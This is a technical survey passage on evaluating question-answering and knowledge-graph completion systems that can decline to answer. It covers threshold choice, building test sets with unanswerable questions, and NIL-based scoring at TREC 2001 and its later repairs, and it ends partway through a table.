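Choosing a threshold can also change the order of systems that don't involve relations. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tests models that sort texts into categories and may reply that none fits. On one data set, two models, Laya and Jev, were almost equally good at giving higher "none" scores to texts that fit no category. Their ranking scores were 0.865 and 0.846, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With thresholds fitted to 60 examples, Jev did better despite its slightly lower ranking score. It caught 45.0% of those texts against Laya's 33.9%, and wrongly rejected 1.8% of the others against 3.7%.

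### A version of TransE that is easier to threshold

TransE represents each entity as a point and each relation as a shift. A fact scores well if adding the shift to the first entity gives a point close to the second entity. A threshold sets the maximum distance at which a fact is accepted, and a global threshold uses the same distance for every relation. A global threshold suits few graphs because relations differ in how many correct answers they allow. For example, a person has one birthplace but may have many professions.

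Speranskaya and colleagues changed the distance so that each relation has its own weights. With d as the gap between the landing point and the second entity, and aᵢ as the relation's weight in dimension i:

distance = a₁d₁² + a₂d₂² + … + aₙdₙ²

In a model called Region, the accepted entities now lie inside an ellipse whose size and shape depend on the relation. With 64 dimensions, Region raised F1 from 0.111 to 0.146 with a global threshold and from 0.161 to 0.220 with separate thresholds, which beats all eight models in the table.

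MRR also rose, from 0.283 to 0.330, so Region ranks answers better as well as being easier to threshold. Its F1 also improves by half when each relation gets its own threshold, so the weights have not made scores fully comparable across relations.

### Earlier tests with checked false facts

Before FB14k-QAQ, *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2018) had already argued that ranking metrics cover only a small part of the possible facts for each relation, and so don't measure a model's overall precision. Researchers also had a yes-or-no test, but they usually made its false facts by swapping in random entities, which made them too easy to reject. Two data sets from 2020 replaced these with plausible falsehoods that people had checked.

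In *Revisiting Evaluation of Knowledge Base Completion Models*, Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2020) collected the top ten answers of two models, RotatE and TuckER, to questions made from 1,000 known facts. They used rules and paid workers to label 28,364 candidate facts, of which 2,976 were true. They then set a threshold for each relation in two ways, one using random false facts and the other using a small labelled set.

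| Model | MRR | Precision, thresholds from random false facts | Precision, thresholds from labelled facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.471 | 10.9% | 42.1% |
| TuckER | 0.468 | 14.4% | 18.5% |
| DistMult | 0.409 | 11.6% | 29.1% |

RotatE went from the lowest precision to the highest with no change to its rankings, but its recall fell from 83.7% to 12.8%. Thresholds tuned on easy false facts were far too low to reject plausible ones, so an accept-or-reject comparison can mislead as badly as MRR if the tuning data are unrealistic.

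Safavi and Koutra (2020), in *CoDEx*, labelled their false facts by hand, including one that Chopin was a conductor. All five of their models had an F1 above 0.97 against random false facts, but between 0.80 and 0.86 against the hand-labelled ones. On the smallest of their graphs, RESCAL was fourth on MRR and first on F1, though only by 0.852 to 0.846. TransE was last on both measures. This is weaker evidence than FB14k-QAQ, because Safavi and Koutra selected the trained models separately for each task instead of scoring the same ones twice.

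### What completion papers report now

Ranking metrics are still the norm in 2026. *When Metrics Disagree* (2026) describes MRR and hits@k on individual data sets as the typical evaluation, and looks for a better way to combine several rank-based metrics into one ranking of models. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) proposes a metric that is still based on ranks, but lets evaluators choose how strictly to penalise a poor rank and corrects for popular entities. In *TRIAGE*, TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026) define completion as a ranking problem and treat yes-or-no judgements of facts separately, as validation.

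Some papers also measure *calibration*, which is how well confidence scores match reality. For example, about 80% of the facts a model scores at 0.8 should be true. *BLADE* (Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues, 2026) reports both MRR and calibration error for four systems on five graphs, and the systems rank in the same order by both measures on every graph. Re-scoring the question-answering systems from TREC 2001 also barely changed their order, so re-scoring does not always cause large reversals.

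However, three of the four systems in *BLADE* are built on the same model, RotatE. The table of calibration errors also leaves out SimKGC, which had a slightly higher MRR than the new system on three of the five graphs and so was the most likely to change places with it. In another test, Shihab and colleagues applied a correction that keeps every candidate in order. It cut the calibration error by 0.014 on one graph and 0.017 on another and left every rank the same, as expected from the invariance argument. The new system's calibration error doubled from 0.018 to 0.036 when the false candidates were near misses.

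Calibration error still doesn't measure what happens at a threshold. The closest test in *BLADE* had three large language models read evidence about 20,622 labelled facts from CoDEx and answer true, false or uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a verdict on 92% of the facts and was right on 88.7% of those. Accepting a verdict only when all three models agreed with high confidence lowered coverage to 66.8% and raised precision to 94.7%. Shihab and colleagues used this test to decide whether the language models were reliable enough to label new facts, but did not give the completion models the same option to decline.

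## Building a test set that contains questions without an answer

A test can measure how well an assistant declines only if it includes questions the assistant ought to decline. Many published test sets have none, so a team usually has to add its own. The source of the added questions affects how hard they are to recognise as unanswerable, and their number directly affects precision. If the share of unanswerable questions rises from 30% to 60%, system B's precision falls from 0.80 to 0.67, even though B hasn't changed.

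### How test sets lose their unanswerable questions

People who build tests for search engines often remove questions without an answer. In *NeuCLIRTech*, Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) describe a test of searching Chinese scientific abstracts, with queries from TREC. They dropped eight topics because human assessors had found fewer than three relevant documents for each.

In *NeuCLIRBench*, which describes a companion test on news articles, Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues (2025) explain that topics with so few relevant documents can make it harder to tell systems apart statistically. They therefore removed 16 of 167 topics in Chinese, 27 of 174 in Persian and 16 of 171 in Russian. Some of these had one or two relevant documents, so not all were unanswerable. Topics had also been filtered earlier, because the people who wrote them searched the collection first and, for one batch,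 had to revise any topic for which they found nothing.

Other test sets contain only answerable questions because of how their makers write the questions. *OntologyBench* (Zhang, Wasserman and Zhu, 2026) turns known medical facts into queries, for example by listing three symptoms of one disease and asking for the disease. Every query therefore has at least one right answer, and the paper's definitions of MRR and hits@k assume at least one relevant document.

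Some test sets include unanswerable questions but leave them out of the score. In *Enhancing Financial Question Answering*, Miola, Spaccavento and colleagues (2026) collected 999 questions about figures in banks' annual reports. The figure was not available for 21 of them. The retrieval score is calculated by looking for the right number in each passage, so they used only the other 978 questions for it.

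All of this is reasonable for comparing search engines, but it becomes a problem when a team reuses the test for an assistant that can decline to answer.

### Kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorts them into six overlapping kinds. An assistant that answers from a fixed set of documents needs a slightly different list. The examples here are for the museum assistant from the first section.

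| Kind | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the source | When does the last bus into town leave? | I can't find this in the museum's documents |
| False premise | Why did the museum sell its Rembrandt? (It never had one.) | Point out the mistake |
| Underspecified | How much is a ticket? (Prices depend on age.) | Ask for the missing detail |
| Outdated | Who is the director now? (The documents are two years old.) | Say how old the information is |
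| Unknown to anyone | Who is the woman in the unsigned portrait? | Say that nobody knows |

*AbstentionBench* also includes subjective questions, such as which painting is the best.

The evaluator has to record the kind of each unanswerable question, because a reply that is right for one kind can be wrong for another. If a user asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, *AbstentionBench* accepts the reply that leopards don't have wings. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found models giving the same sort of reply when it was false. They asked about items that the makers of the video game Minecraft added after the date of the assistant's documents. Copper horse armour gives 4 armour points, for example, but when asked how many it gives, the model Qwen3 32B replied that there was no such item, so it would give 0.

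Thakur and colleagues call this *premise denial* and count it as a failure, because the model couldn't know that the item didn't exist. It is another form of the false "no answer exists" claim from the first section.

### Where to get the questions

The best test questions come from real users, if the team has them. They come in the proportions the assistant will face, and nobody wrote them to be hard or easy. WikiQA's questions came from search logs, and 59% of them had no answer. A new product has no logs, though, and even with logs, somebody has to check every question against the source. *AbstentionBench* left out a version of Natural Questions, a set of web search queries, because many of the queries marked as unanswerable could be answered.

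The second method is to take an answerable question and remove the answer from the source. *AbstentionBench* did this with three sets of maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. A word problem about shopping might then be reduced to "How much change does she get?" This tests whether a model notices that it lacks information, but questions this bare should be easy to spot. It is a weaker test of a harder and more common case, in which the documents discuss the right subject but leave out one fact.

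Deleting a page from the source also doesn't delete it from the model's memory. A model that saw the page in training may still answer correctly, and the evaluator would have to count that as a wrong answer or drop the question. Thakur and colleagues avoid this by using dates:

1. They saved the Minecraft wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and gave the assistants only those 2,642 pages.
2. They collected 170 pages that the wiki's editors created later.
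3. A language model wrote a short scenario from the old pages, then added a question. For an unanswerable question, the answer came from a new page. For an answerable one, it came from an old page.
4. A second model searched the old pages for the answer to each unanswerable question and rejected the question if it found one.

The scenario makes the test harder. A player might describe riding across the plains before asking about the new armour, so the search returns pages that look useful but are about horses. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one of the passages behind the scenario. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, all ten models they tested became better at declining to answer unanswerable questions.

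They also tried to remove clues in the wording. A model could learn to decline any question that contains "new" or "recently" without looking at the documents, so they rejected questions with such words, or with a month or a year. They compared three models as question writers and chose the one whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording alone. Any team can run a similar check by training a simple classifier on only the text of the questions. If the classifier can separate the two groups, the assistant could also do so without reading the documents.

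To check whether the models had memorised the new pages, Thakur and colleagues asked them the unanswerable questions without any documents. GPT-OSS 120B did best, at 19.8%. Its training data ended before any of the new pages existed, so it must have been guessing from older rules of the game. No model with an unpublished training date did better, so there is no sign that any of them had memorised the pages. The result also shows that about a fifth of the answers to "unanswerable" questions can be right by luck.

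People can also write unanswerable questions that are meant to mislead. The best-known example is SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released in 2018. The original SQuAD asked a system to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. SQuAD 2.0 added questions, written by paid workers, that a paragraph seemed to answer but didn't. If a paragraph gives the year a town's bridge opened, for example, a worker might ask when its tunnel opened. This tests whether a system compares the details of the question with the text or picks the only date it can find. But the workers could see the paragraph and real users can't, so the workers' questions may resemble the text far more than users' questions would.

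SQuAD 2.0 also shows a danger in giving a correct refusal the same credit as a correct answer. About half of its test questions were unanswerable, so a system that declined every question would score about 50%. Scored the same way, that system would get 30% on the 100 questions given to A and B. If 60% of the questions were unanswerable, it would get 60% and A would get 24%.

*Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) makes the near-misses harder. It presents a way to generate unanswerable questions that need facts from several documents, with adjustable difficulty.

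The easiest method is to have a language model generate questions on subjects that the document collection doesn't cover. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o a few example questions from a collection and asked for questions that the collection could not answer, on subjects such as cooking, travel and sport. For each collection, the study mixed 250 of these with 250 normal questions and tested whether two kinds of system searched the documents only when they should.

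| Collection | Fixed pipeline, F1 | Model decides for itself, F1 | Always search, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 95.7 | 98.8 | 66.7 |
| English grammar forum | 96.6 | 99.8 | 66.7 |
| Claims of general fact | 87.9 | 64.6 | 66.7 |

A system that always searched, without deciding whether it should, still scored 66.7. On the two narrow subjects, the other systems were almost perfect, because a question about pasta looks nothing like a question about mortgages. The third collection covers nearly everything, so its off-topic questions were much more like its on-topic ones.

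This experiment tests the decision to search rather than the decision to answer, but the same weakness would affect both. A finance assistant that declines a question about pasta may still invent an interest rate. A few off-topic questions are worth including as a basic check, scored separately, but if they make up most of the unanswerable group, almost any system will look good at declining.

### How well models do on these questions

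The main measure in *AbstentionBench* is the share of questions needing an abstention on which the model abstained, and it varies widely by data set. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions about unknowable things, such as future events. Some scored close to zero on MediQ, a medical set from which the evaluators had removed all details about the patient. So a model can fail to abstain even when a person would easily see that the question is incomplete. Making a model larger had almost no effect on average.

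These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, including several from 2026. They let the models search the wiki and turned off extended reasoning where they could. These are six of their results with a single search.

| Model | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions | Unanswerable questions on which it admitted not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
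| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 56.8% | 87.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.4% | 68.1% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.6% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.0% | 77.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 99.4% | 72.0% | 13.0% |

Qwen3.5 27B is the most accurate of the six on answerable questions and the second worst on unanswerable ones. Across the whole set, larger models were more accurate, but neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at declining to answer when they should. Most of the models are small or medium-sized, so the strongest current systems may do better.

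More searching doesn't always help either. Averaged over all models and settings, models said they didn't know on 17.1% of unanswerable questions without documents and on 56.4% with one search. When they could ask for up to two more searches, that share fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly said it didn't know about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. In a test with only answerable questions, the extra searches would have looked like a small improvement.

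The evidence on whether reasoning helps models abstain is mixed. *AbstentionBench* found that two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that such models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but often don't act on it. If so, a separate confidence score may be able to use this signal even when the model's reply doesn't.

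When models in *DeclineCraft* answered without documents, turning on reasoning significantly lowered the scores of 8 of 13 models and raised none. With documents, it lowered Gemma 4 31B's score from 83.3% to 65.0% but raised Qwen3 8B's from 35.0% to 63.4%. The findings on reasoning change if premise denials count as refusals, which is closer to the rule in *AbstentionBench*, so the two benchmarks' scores are not directly comparable.

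### Checking that there really is no answer

A label of "unanswerable" usually means that somebody looked for an answer and didn't find one. That is weaker than knowing there is none, especially in a large collection. Proving that a question is answerable is easier, because it takes only one good passage.

Search evaluations have the same difficulty, since nobody can read 400,000 abstracts for every query. They deal with it by *pooling*. For *NeuCLIRTech*, assessors judged the top 20 or 35 documents from each participating system, and anything outside this pool counts as not relevant. But the best basic search system that Lawrie and colleagues tried later had 13% of its top 20 results unjudged, and it got no credit for any that were relevant. They advise researchers to report how many of the top results were judged.

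If a labeller misses a relevant document, a system's search score usually drops slightly, but missing a single answer makes an "unanswerable" label wrong. These wrong labels lower the best systems' scores most, because those systems are most likely to find the answers the labeller missed. B answered 4 of the 30 questions labelled unanswerable. If 2 of those answers were correct, B's precision would be 42/50, or 0.84, instead of 0.80.

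An evaluator can adapt pooling to answers like this:

1. Run several different systems on every question, with their thresholds turned off so that they always answer. Include at least one that retrieves many more passages than usual.
2. Collect all the different answers, along with the passages behind them.
3. Have a person check each answer against the source without knowing which system gave it.
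4. If any answer is correct, relabel the question as answerable and add the answer to the accepted list.
5. Repeat the check whenever a new system answers a question that still has the "unanswerable" label.

The last step matters because later systems may be better than any in the original pool. The evaluator should also recheck a sample of questions that every system declined or got wrong, since systems with similar search methods can all miss the same page.

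Besides the automatic search, Thakur and colleagues checked all the unanswerable questions by hand against the old wiki pages. They found no answers there, but removed 21 questions that made no sense, such as ones about materials that aren't in the game.

They kept some borderline questions, such as whether a new copper tool can have the same enchantment as existing iron ones. A player could reasonably guess yes, but the old pages don't establish it, so they expect the model to decline. Declining would be the right policy for questions about a company's refund rules, where a plausible guess could cost money, but many users of a game assistant would prefer the guess. Before labelling, the team has to decide whether the model should guess in such cases, or two labellers will mark the same question differently.

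### Matching the share of unanswerable questions to real use

Test makers often choose a convenient share of unanswerable questions, such as half. *DeclineCraft* has 700 answerable questions and 300 unanswerable ones, while the unanswerable share in TREC's 2001 test was much lower. A company can't learn from these numbers how often its own customers will ask something its manuals don't cover.

Precision depends heavily on the share of unanswerable questions. B answered 40 of the 70 answerable questions correctly and 6 wrongly, and it answered 4 of the 30 unanswerable ones, so its precision was 40/(40 + 6 + 4) = 40/50, or 0.80. If the test set had the same 70 answerable questions but 105 unanswerable ones, the unanswerable share would be 60%. At the same error rates, B would answer 14 of the 105, and its precision would fall to 40/(40 + 6 + 14) = 40/60, or 0.67.

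The general formula uses three rates that the team can measure on any test, and one share that it has to estimate from real use:

- c is the share of answerable questions that the system answers correctly;
- w is the share of answerable questions that it answers wrongly;
- f is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers;
- u is the share of users' questions that are unanswerable.

coverage = (1 − u)(c + w) + uf

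precision = (1 − u)c / coverage

For B, c is 40/70, w is 6/70 and f is 4/30. For A, c is 0.6, and because A answers every question, w is 0.4 and f is 1.

| Unanswerable share in use | A's precision | B's precision | B's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 66% |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.85 | 60% |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 | 34% |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.31 | 19% |

The team can make the same correction by weighting each test question. If q is the unanswerable share of the test, each answerable question gets a weight of (1 − u)/(1 − q) and each unanswerable one gets a weight of u/q. Weighting is more convenient for measures other than precision, because the team can add up the weights wherever it would have counted questions.

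B beats A at every share below 100%, but which of two real models is better can depend on the share. These estimates use the rates for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B in the *DeclineCraft* results. They count a partly correct answer as half right and a premise denial as wrong.

| Unanswerable share in use | Llama 3.3 70B, precision | Qwen3.5 27B, precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
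| 60% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The two models perform equally well when about a quarter of the questions are unanswerable. A company whose customers rarely ask about missing topics would choose the wrong model if it relied on a test where 60% of the questions were unanswerable.

The share of questions without an answer can also change by accident within one experiment. Miola and colleagues measured how accurately a model answered when the search had found the right figure. Judging by their question counts, they also kept the 21 questions without a figure in every comparison. These made up 12% of the questions for the weakest search setting and 2% for the strongest, so part of any difference in accuracy between settings may come from this difference in share.

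A team can estimate u by labelling a random sample of real questions. If 60 out of 200 are unanswerable, the true share is probably between about 24% and 36%. Over that range, B's precision falls only from 0.82 to 0.78, so a rough estimate is often good enough.

However, reweighting can't correct for a test set with the wrong kinds of unanswerable questions. Suppose 20 of B's 30 unanswerable questions were off-topic and 10 were near-misses, and B declined all the off-topic ones but answered 4 near-misses. If all the unanswerable questions users ask are near-misses, f is 0.4 instead of 0.13. With the unanswerable share still at 30%, B would answer 12 of them, and its precision would fall to 40/58, or 0.69, almost as large a drop as from doubling the share. Measuring f separately for each kind and weighting each result by how often users ask that kind would correct this, but it requires enough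 test questions of every kind.

For these reasons, evaluators should report separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions alongside any combined score. Thakur and colleagues do this, and their results show a problem with Trust-Align 3B, a small model that its developers trained to decline to answer. It declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

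B answers 57% of answerable questions correctly, answers 9% wrongly and declines 34%. It answers 13% of unanswerable questions and declines 87%. A company that expects only 10% of its customers' questions to be unanswerable can put these rates into the formula and get a precision of 0.85 without running the test again.

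## Allowing "no answer" as an entry in a ranked list

The most obvious way to repair MRR is to keep the unanswerable questions in the test and let systems put NIL in their lists. NIL counts as correct if the source has no answer and as wrong if it does. This rewards a system for recognising unanswerable questions, but the system can earn part of the credit without recognising any of them. A wrong answer to an answerable question is also still penalised no more than a refusal.

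### NIL at TREC 2001

In 2001, TREC systems still returned up to five ranked responses per question, but any of them could now be NIL, meaning "no answer". NIST's *Proceedings* (2001) lists this among several changes meant to make the task more realistic and more difficult.

According to NIST's *Main Task* (2002), the organisers dropped eight questions before scoring, leaving 492. Of these, 49 had no known answer in the document collection. That number was higher at first, because the organisers' assessors had missed some answers that participating systems later found.

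Two measures describe how well a system uses NIL:

NIL precision = correct NILs / all NILs returned

NIL recall = correct NILs / unanswerable questions

Of the 492 questions, 49 were unanswerable, so a system that returned NIL for every question would have a precision of 0.10. NIST's results slide, *Detecting No Answer*, lists only five runs with a precision above 0.25. (A run is one system's output for the whole test.) The recall figures below are calculated from the 49 unanswerable questions.

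| Run | NILs returned | Correct | NIL precision | NIL recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCC1 | 41 | 31 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| orcl1 | 82 | 35 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| insight | 120 | 38 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| ICTQA10a | 35 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| ICTQA10b | 55 | 15 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| NIL for every question | 492 | 49 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

(The slide gives 0.37 for insight, which would fit 102 NILs rather than the 120 it prints.)

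LCC1 was far ahead of the rest. The orcl1 run recognised four more unanswerable questions than LCC1, but it also returned NIL for 47 questions that had an answer, compared with 10 for LCC1. If B worded its 50 refusals as NIL, its NIL recall would be 26/30, or 0.87, but its NIL precision would be 26/50, or 0.52. B would then be falsely claiming 24 times that the manuals contain no answer, so it would do better to say "I don't know".

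Like precision on answered questions, NIL precision depends on the share of unanswerable questions. LCC1 returned a false NIL for 2.3% of answerable questions. At the same error rates, its NIL precision would be 0.92 if 30% of the test questions were unanswerable.

Rewarding NIL also does not measure whether a system can detect when its own answer is doubtful, and NIST got too little data from the separate "UNSURE" option to test that.

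### Hedging with NIL

A system can get part of the credit by putting NIL fifth, at the bottom of every list. NIL then scores 1/5 of a point on each unanswerable question, which adds 49/492 × 1/5, or about 0.02, to the system's MRR. The system gives up only the candidate that would otherwise have been fifth.

*Data-Intensive Question Answering* (Brill, Lin and colleagues, 2001) describes a Microsoft system that looked for answers on the web, searched the TREC collection for supporting documents, and returned its four best answers followed by NIL, meaning "no answer". Microsoft submitted two versions, and both scored an MRR of 0.347. About 6% of that came from NIL, although neither version tried to detect unanswerable questions.

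The reason they give is that they had no training data for calibrating the system's scores. The absolute values of the scores were only weakly related to whether an answer was right, and the order of the answers was a much better guide. They therefore trained the final ranking on 200 earlier questions to maximize MRR, and they say its scores have no meaning beyond the order they produce. This training would not have given them a score they could compare with a threshold. In a later paper, *An Analysis of the AskMSR Question-Answering System*, Brill, Dumais and Banko observe that a wrong answer is often worse than none, and explore ways to predict when the system is likely to be wrong.

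The rank given to NIL determines whether the hedge raises the score. Suppose a system inserts NIL at rank j in every list of five, moving the candidates from rank j onward down one place and dropping the fifth. Let u be the share of questions that are unanswerable, and hᵢ the share of all questions whose first correct candidate was at rank i before the insertion.

1. NIL earns 1/j on each unanswerable question, so MRR rises by u/j.
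2. A first correct candidate at rank i, where i is at least j and less than 5, moves to rank i + 1 and loses 1/(i(i + 1)).
3. A first correct candidate at rank 5 drops out and loses 1/5.

The hedge raises MRR when the gain is greater than the losses:

u/j > hⱼ/(j(j + 1)) + … + h₄/20 + h₅/5

For j = 5 only the last term remains, and the condition becomes u > h₅. Putting NIL in fifth place therefore raises the score whenever unanswerable questions outnumber questions whose first correct answer is in fifth place. At TREC 2001, it would have lowered a system's score only if the system had first answered correctly in fifth place on at least 50 questions.

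For j = 1 the condition is:

u > h₁/2 + h₂/6 + h₃/12 + h₄/20 + h₅/5

If 10% of questions are unanswerable, a system that ranks the right answer first on more than 20% of all questions would lower its MRR by putting NIL at the top of every list. But the MRR lost on answerable questions can never be more than half their share of all questions, (1 − u)/2, where u is the unanswerable share. So when more than a third of the questions are unanswerable, as in WikiQA, any system that doesn't yet use NIL can raise its MRR this way, even though an assistant that showed only the top entry would then never answer anything.

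NIL precision reveals this kind of hedging, because a system that adds NIL to every list has a NIL recall of 1 but a NIL precision equal to the share of unanswerable questions.

### Counting NIL only in first place

In 2004, Sakai, in *New Performance Metrics based on Multigrade Relevance*, proposed giving credit for NIL only at rank 1. This was part of a new score called Q-measure, which can give an exact answer ("July 14, 1789") more credit than a vague one ("1789") and can handle questions with several answers. For a question with one correct answer, worth g points and returned at rank r, it simplifies to:

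Q-measure = (g + 1) / (g + r)

Sakai typically sets g to 3 for the best kind of answer. That answer then scores 1 in first place, 0.8 in second and 0.5 in fifth. On an unanswerable question, NIL scores 1 in first place and 0 anywhere else.

The rule makes NIL in fifth place worthless, but a system can still hedge by putting NIL first in every list. This moves a correct top answer down to second place, which lowers the score for that question by 0.2 under Q-measure and would lower it by 0.5 under reciprocal rank. Suppose 10% of the questions are unanswerable, and a system has a fully correct answer in first place for 40% of the questions and no correct answer for the rest. The hedge would lower its average Q-measure by 0.08 through the questions it had answered correctly and raise it by 0.10 through the unanswerable ones. Sakai's experiment could not show this, because the system tested could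 not detect unanswerable questions and all 195 test questions were answerable.

Sakai also defended ranked lists in general, after TREC had switched in 2002 to one answer per question. He argued that a short list is acceptable in some products, and that scoring only the first answer discards information, so a reliable test would need many more questions. For example, a very good system that happened to put the right answer second every time would score zero. The argument is fair for developers comparing rankers on a small test, but an assistant that shows only one answer should score zero in that case, because its users would never see the right answer.

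### Scoring where the list stops

Liu, Moffat and colleagues (2016), in *Quit While Ahead*, treat the length of the list as part of the system's response. A system that has nothing good to offer should be able to return a short list or an empty one. To score this, they add an imaginary *terminal item* after the last candidate, and its value depends on the question:

- If the question has no correct answer, the terminal item is worth 1.
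- If it has some, the terminal item is worth the share of them that the list contains.

They call the new version of reciprocal rank RR′. If the list contains a correct answer, RR′ equals ordinary reciprocal rank, because the terminal item comes later. If correct answers exist but the list contains none of them, the terminal item is worth 0, and so is the list. If no correct answer exists, the terminal item is the first "correct" entry, so a list of d wrong candidates scores:

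RR′ = 1/(d + 1)

An empty list scores 1, a list with one wrong candidate scores 1/2, and a list with five scores 1/6. In effect, the scoring adds NIL to the end of every list, so a system no longer gains an advantage by adding its own.

The same item works in metrics that look at the whole list. *Rank-biased precision* (RBP) assumes that a reader always looks at the first item and then moves from each item to the next with a fixed probability s. With rᵢ as 1 for a correct item at rank i and 0 for a wrong one, and z as the value of the terminal item, the new version is:

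RBP′ = (1 − s)(r₁ + r₂s + r₃s² + … + r_d sᵈ⁻¹) + zsᵈ

Liu and colleagues also adapt *average precision* (AP), which averages the precision at each correct item, and *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), which gives less credit to correct items further down the list and divides the total by the best possible one. Their examples use short lists with s set to 0.5, where 1 stands for a correct item and 0 for a wrong one.

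| List | Correct items that exist | RR′ | RBP′ | NDCG′ | AP′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.431 | 0.250 |
| 1 1 1 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 1 1 0 0 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.971 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.306 |
| 1 0 1 0 0 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.646 | 0.678 | 0.491 |

All the metrics except RR′ penalise the two wrong items after three correct ones. In the last two rows, RBP′ and NDCG′ give a higher score to a single correct item, while AP′ gives a higher score to two correct items mixed with three wrong ones.

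When a correct answer exists, none of the four penalises a list that is entirely wrong. The terminal item is worth 0 in that case, so an empty list, one wrong answer and five wrong answers all score 0.

### Re-scoring the TREC 2001 systems

Liu and colleagues tested the new metrics on the 47 of 67 submitted TREC 2001 runs that are available for download. If a list contained NIL, they replaced NIL and everything after it with the terminal item. They treated lists with fewer than five entries as deliberately short. Full lists without NIL kept their original scores, since nothing in them marked a stopping point.

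They compared the old and new orders of the systems with *Kendall's tau*. For every pair of systems, the two orders either agree on which is better or disagree:

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The 47 systems form 1,081 pairs, so, assuming no ties, we can estimate from each tau how many pairs changed places.

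| Metrics compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs reversed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| RR and RR′ | 0.960 | 22 |
| NDCG and NDCG′ | 0.958 | 23 |
| RBP and RBP′ | 0.916 | 45 |
| AP and AP′ | 0.870 | 70 |

In one pair that RR′ reversed, a system overtook a slightly higher-scoring one because it cut its lists short often and at the right moments. But RR′ reversed only about 2% of the pairs, compared with 17 of 25 when Speranskaya and colleagues gave knowledge graph models a single threshold.

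The two scores had little room to differ, so their agreement offers little reassurance. Only a tenth of the questions were unanswerable, and about 16,000 of the 23,124 lists were full lists without NIL, which kept their old scores. Even when a list contained NIL, the new rule usually left its score unchanged. On an unanswerable question, NIL at rank i earned 1/i under the TREC rule. Cutting the list there leaves i − 1 wrong candidates, so RR′ is 1/((i − 1) + 1), also 1/i.

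That leaves two ways for a system's RR′ to differ from its old score. The system loses credit if it placed NIL above the first correct answer, and it gains credit if it returned a short list without NIL for an unanswerable question. Many of the short lists were short because the system had found no more answers, so their length is weak evidence of its judgement.

Hedging with NIL also still worked. Liu and colleagues found two systems, presumably the two from Microsoft, that put NIL in fifth place in every list. Cutting those lists before NIL leaves four candidates, so the systems still score 1/5 on each unanswerable question, while a competitor with five candidates and no NIL scores 0. Under the full definition, that competitor would score 1/6.

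Both scores already gave credit for NIL, so a tau of 0.960 shows that two ways of giving this credit produce similar orders, not that plain MRR would have produced the same order as either.

### A wrong answer still costs too little

RR′ can favour answering even when the answer is very likely to be wrong. Suppose a system has one candidate for a question. Let a be the probability that the source contains an answer, and p the probability that the candidate is correct if it does. The expected scores are:

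- for an empty list, 1 − a;
- for the candidate, ap + (1 − a)/2.

Answering therefore pays when:

ap > (1 − a)/2

The left-hand side is the overall chance that the user gets a correct answer. The right-hand side depends only on how likely the question is to be unanswerable.

| Probability that an answer exists | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
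| 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |

If 90% of questions about medicine doses have an answer in the source, an assistant scores best by showing any answer with more than a 1 in 20 chance of being right. The threshold would be the same for questions about museum opening times, because the formula leaves out the harm an error does. TREC's rule gives the same condition if the system lists its candidate first and NIL second. If the system may return only one entry, the condition is ap > 1 − a, which is stricter but also leaves out harm.

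As the list gets longer, a guess needs even less chance of being right to be worth adding. After d candidates, adding another raises the expected score if the chance that it is the first correct one is above (1 − a)/(d + 2). With a at 0.7, this threshold is 0.15 for the first candidate and 0.05 for the fifth.

The example systems show how much these repairs help. Suppose A returns its three candidates every time, while B returns one answer, or NIL when it declines (an empty list for RR′). A can also hedge by replacing its third candidate with NIL without lowering its score, because its first correct candidate is never third.

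| Score | A, 30% unanswerable | B, 30% unanswerable | A, 10% unanswerable | B, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
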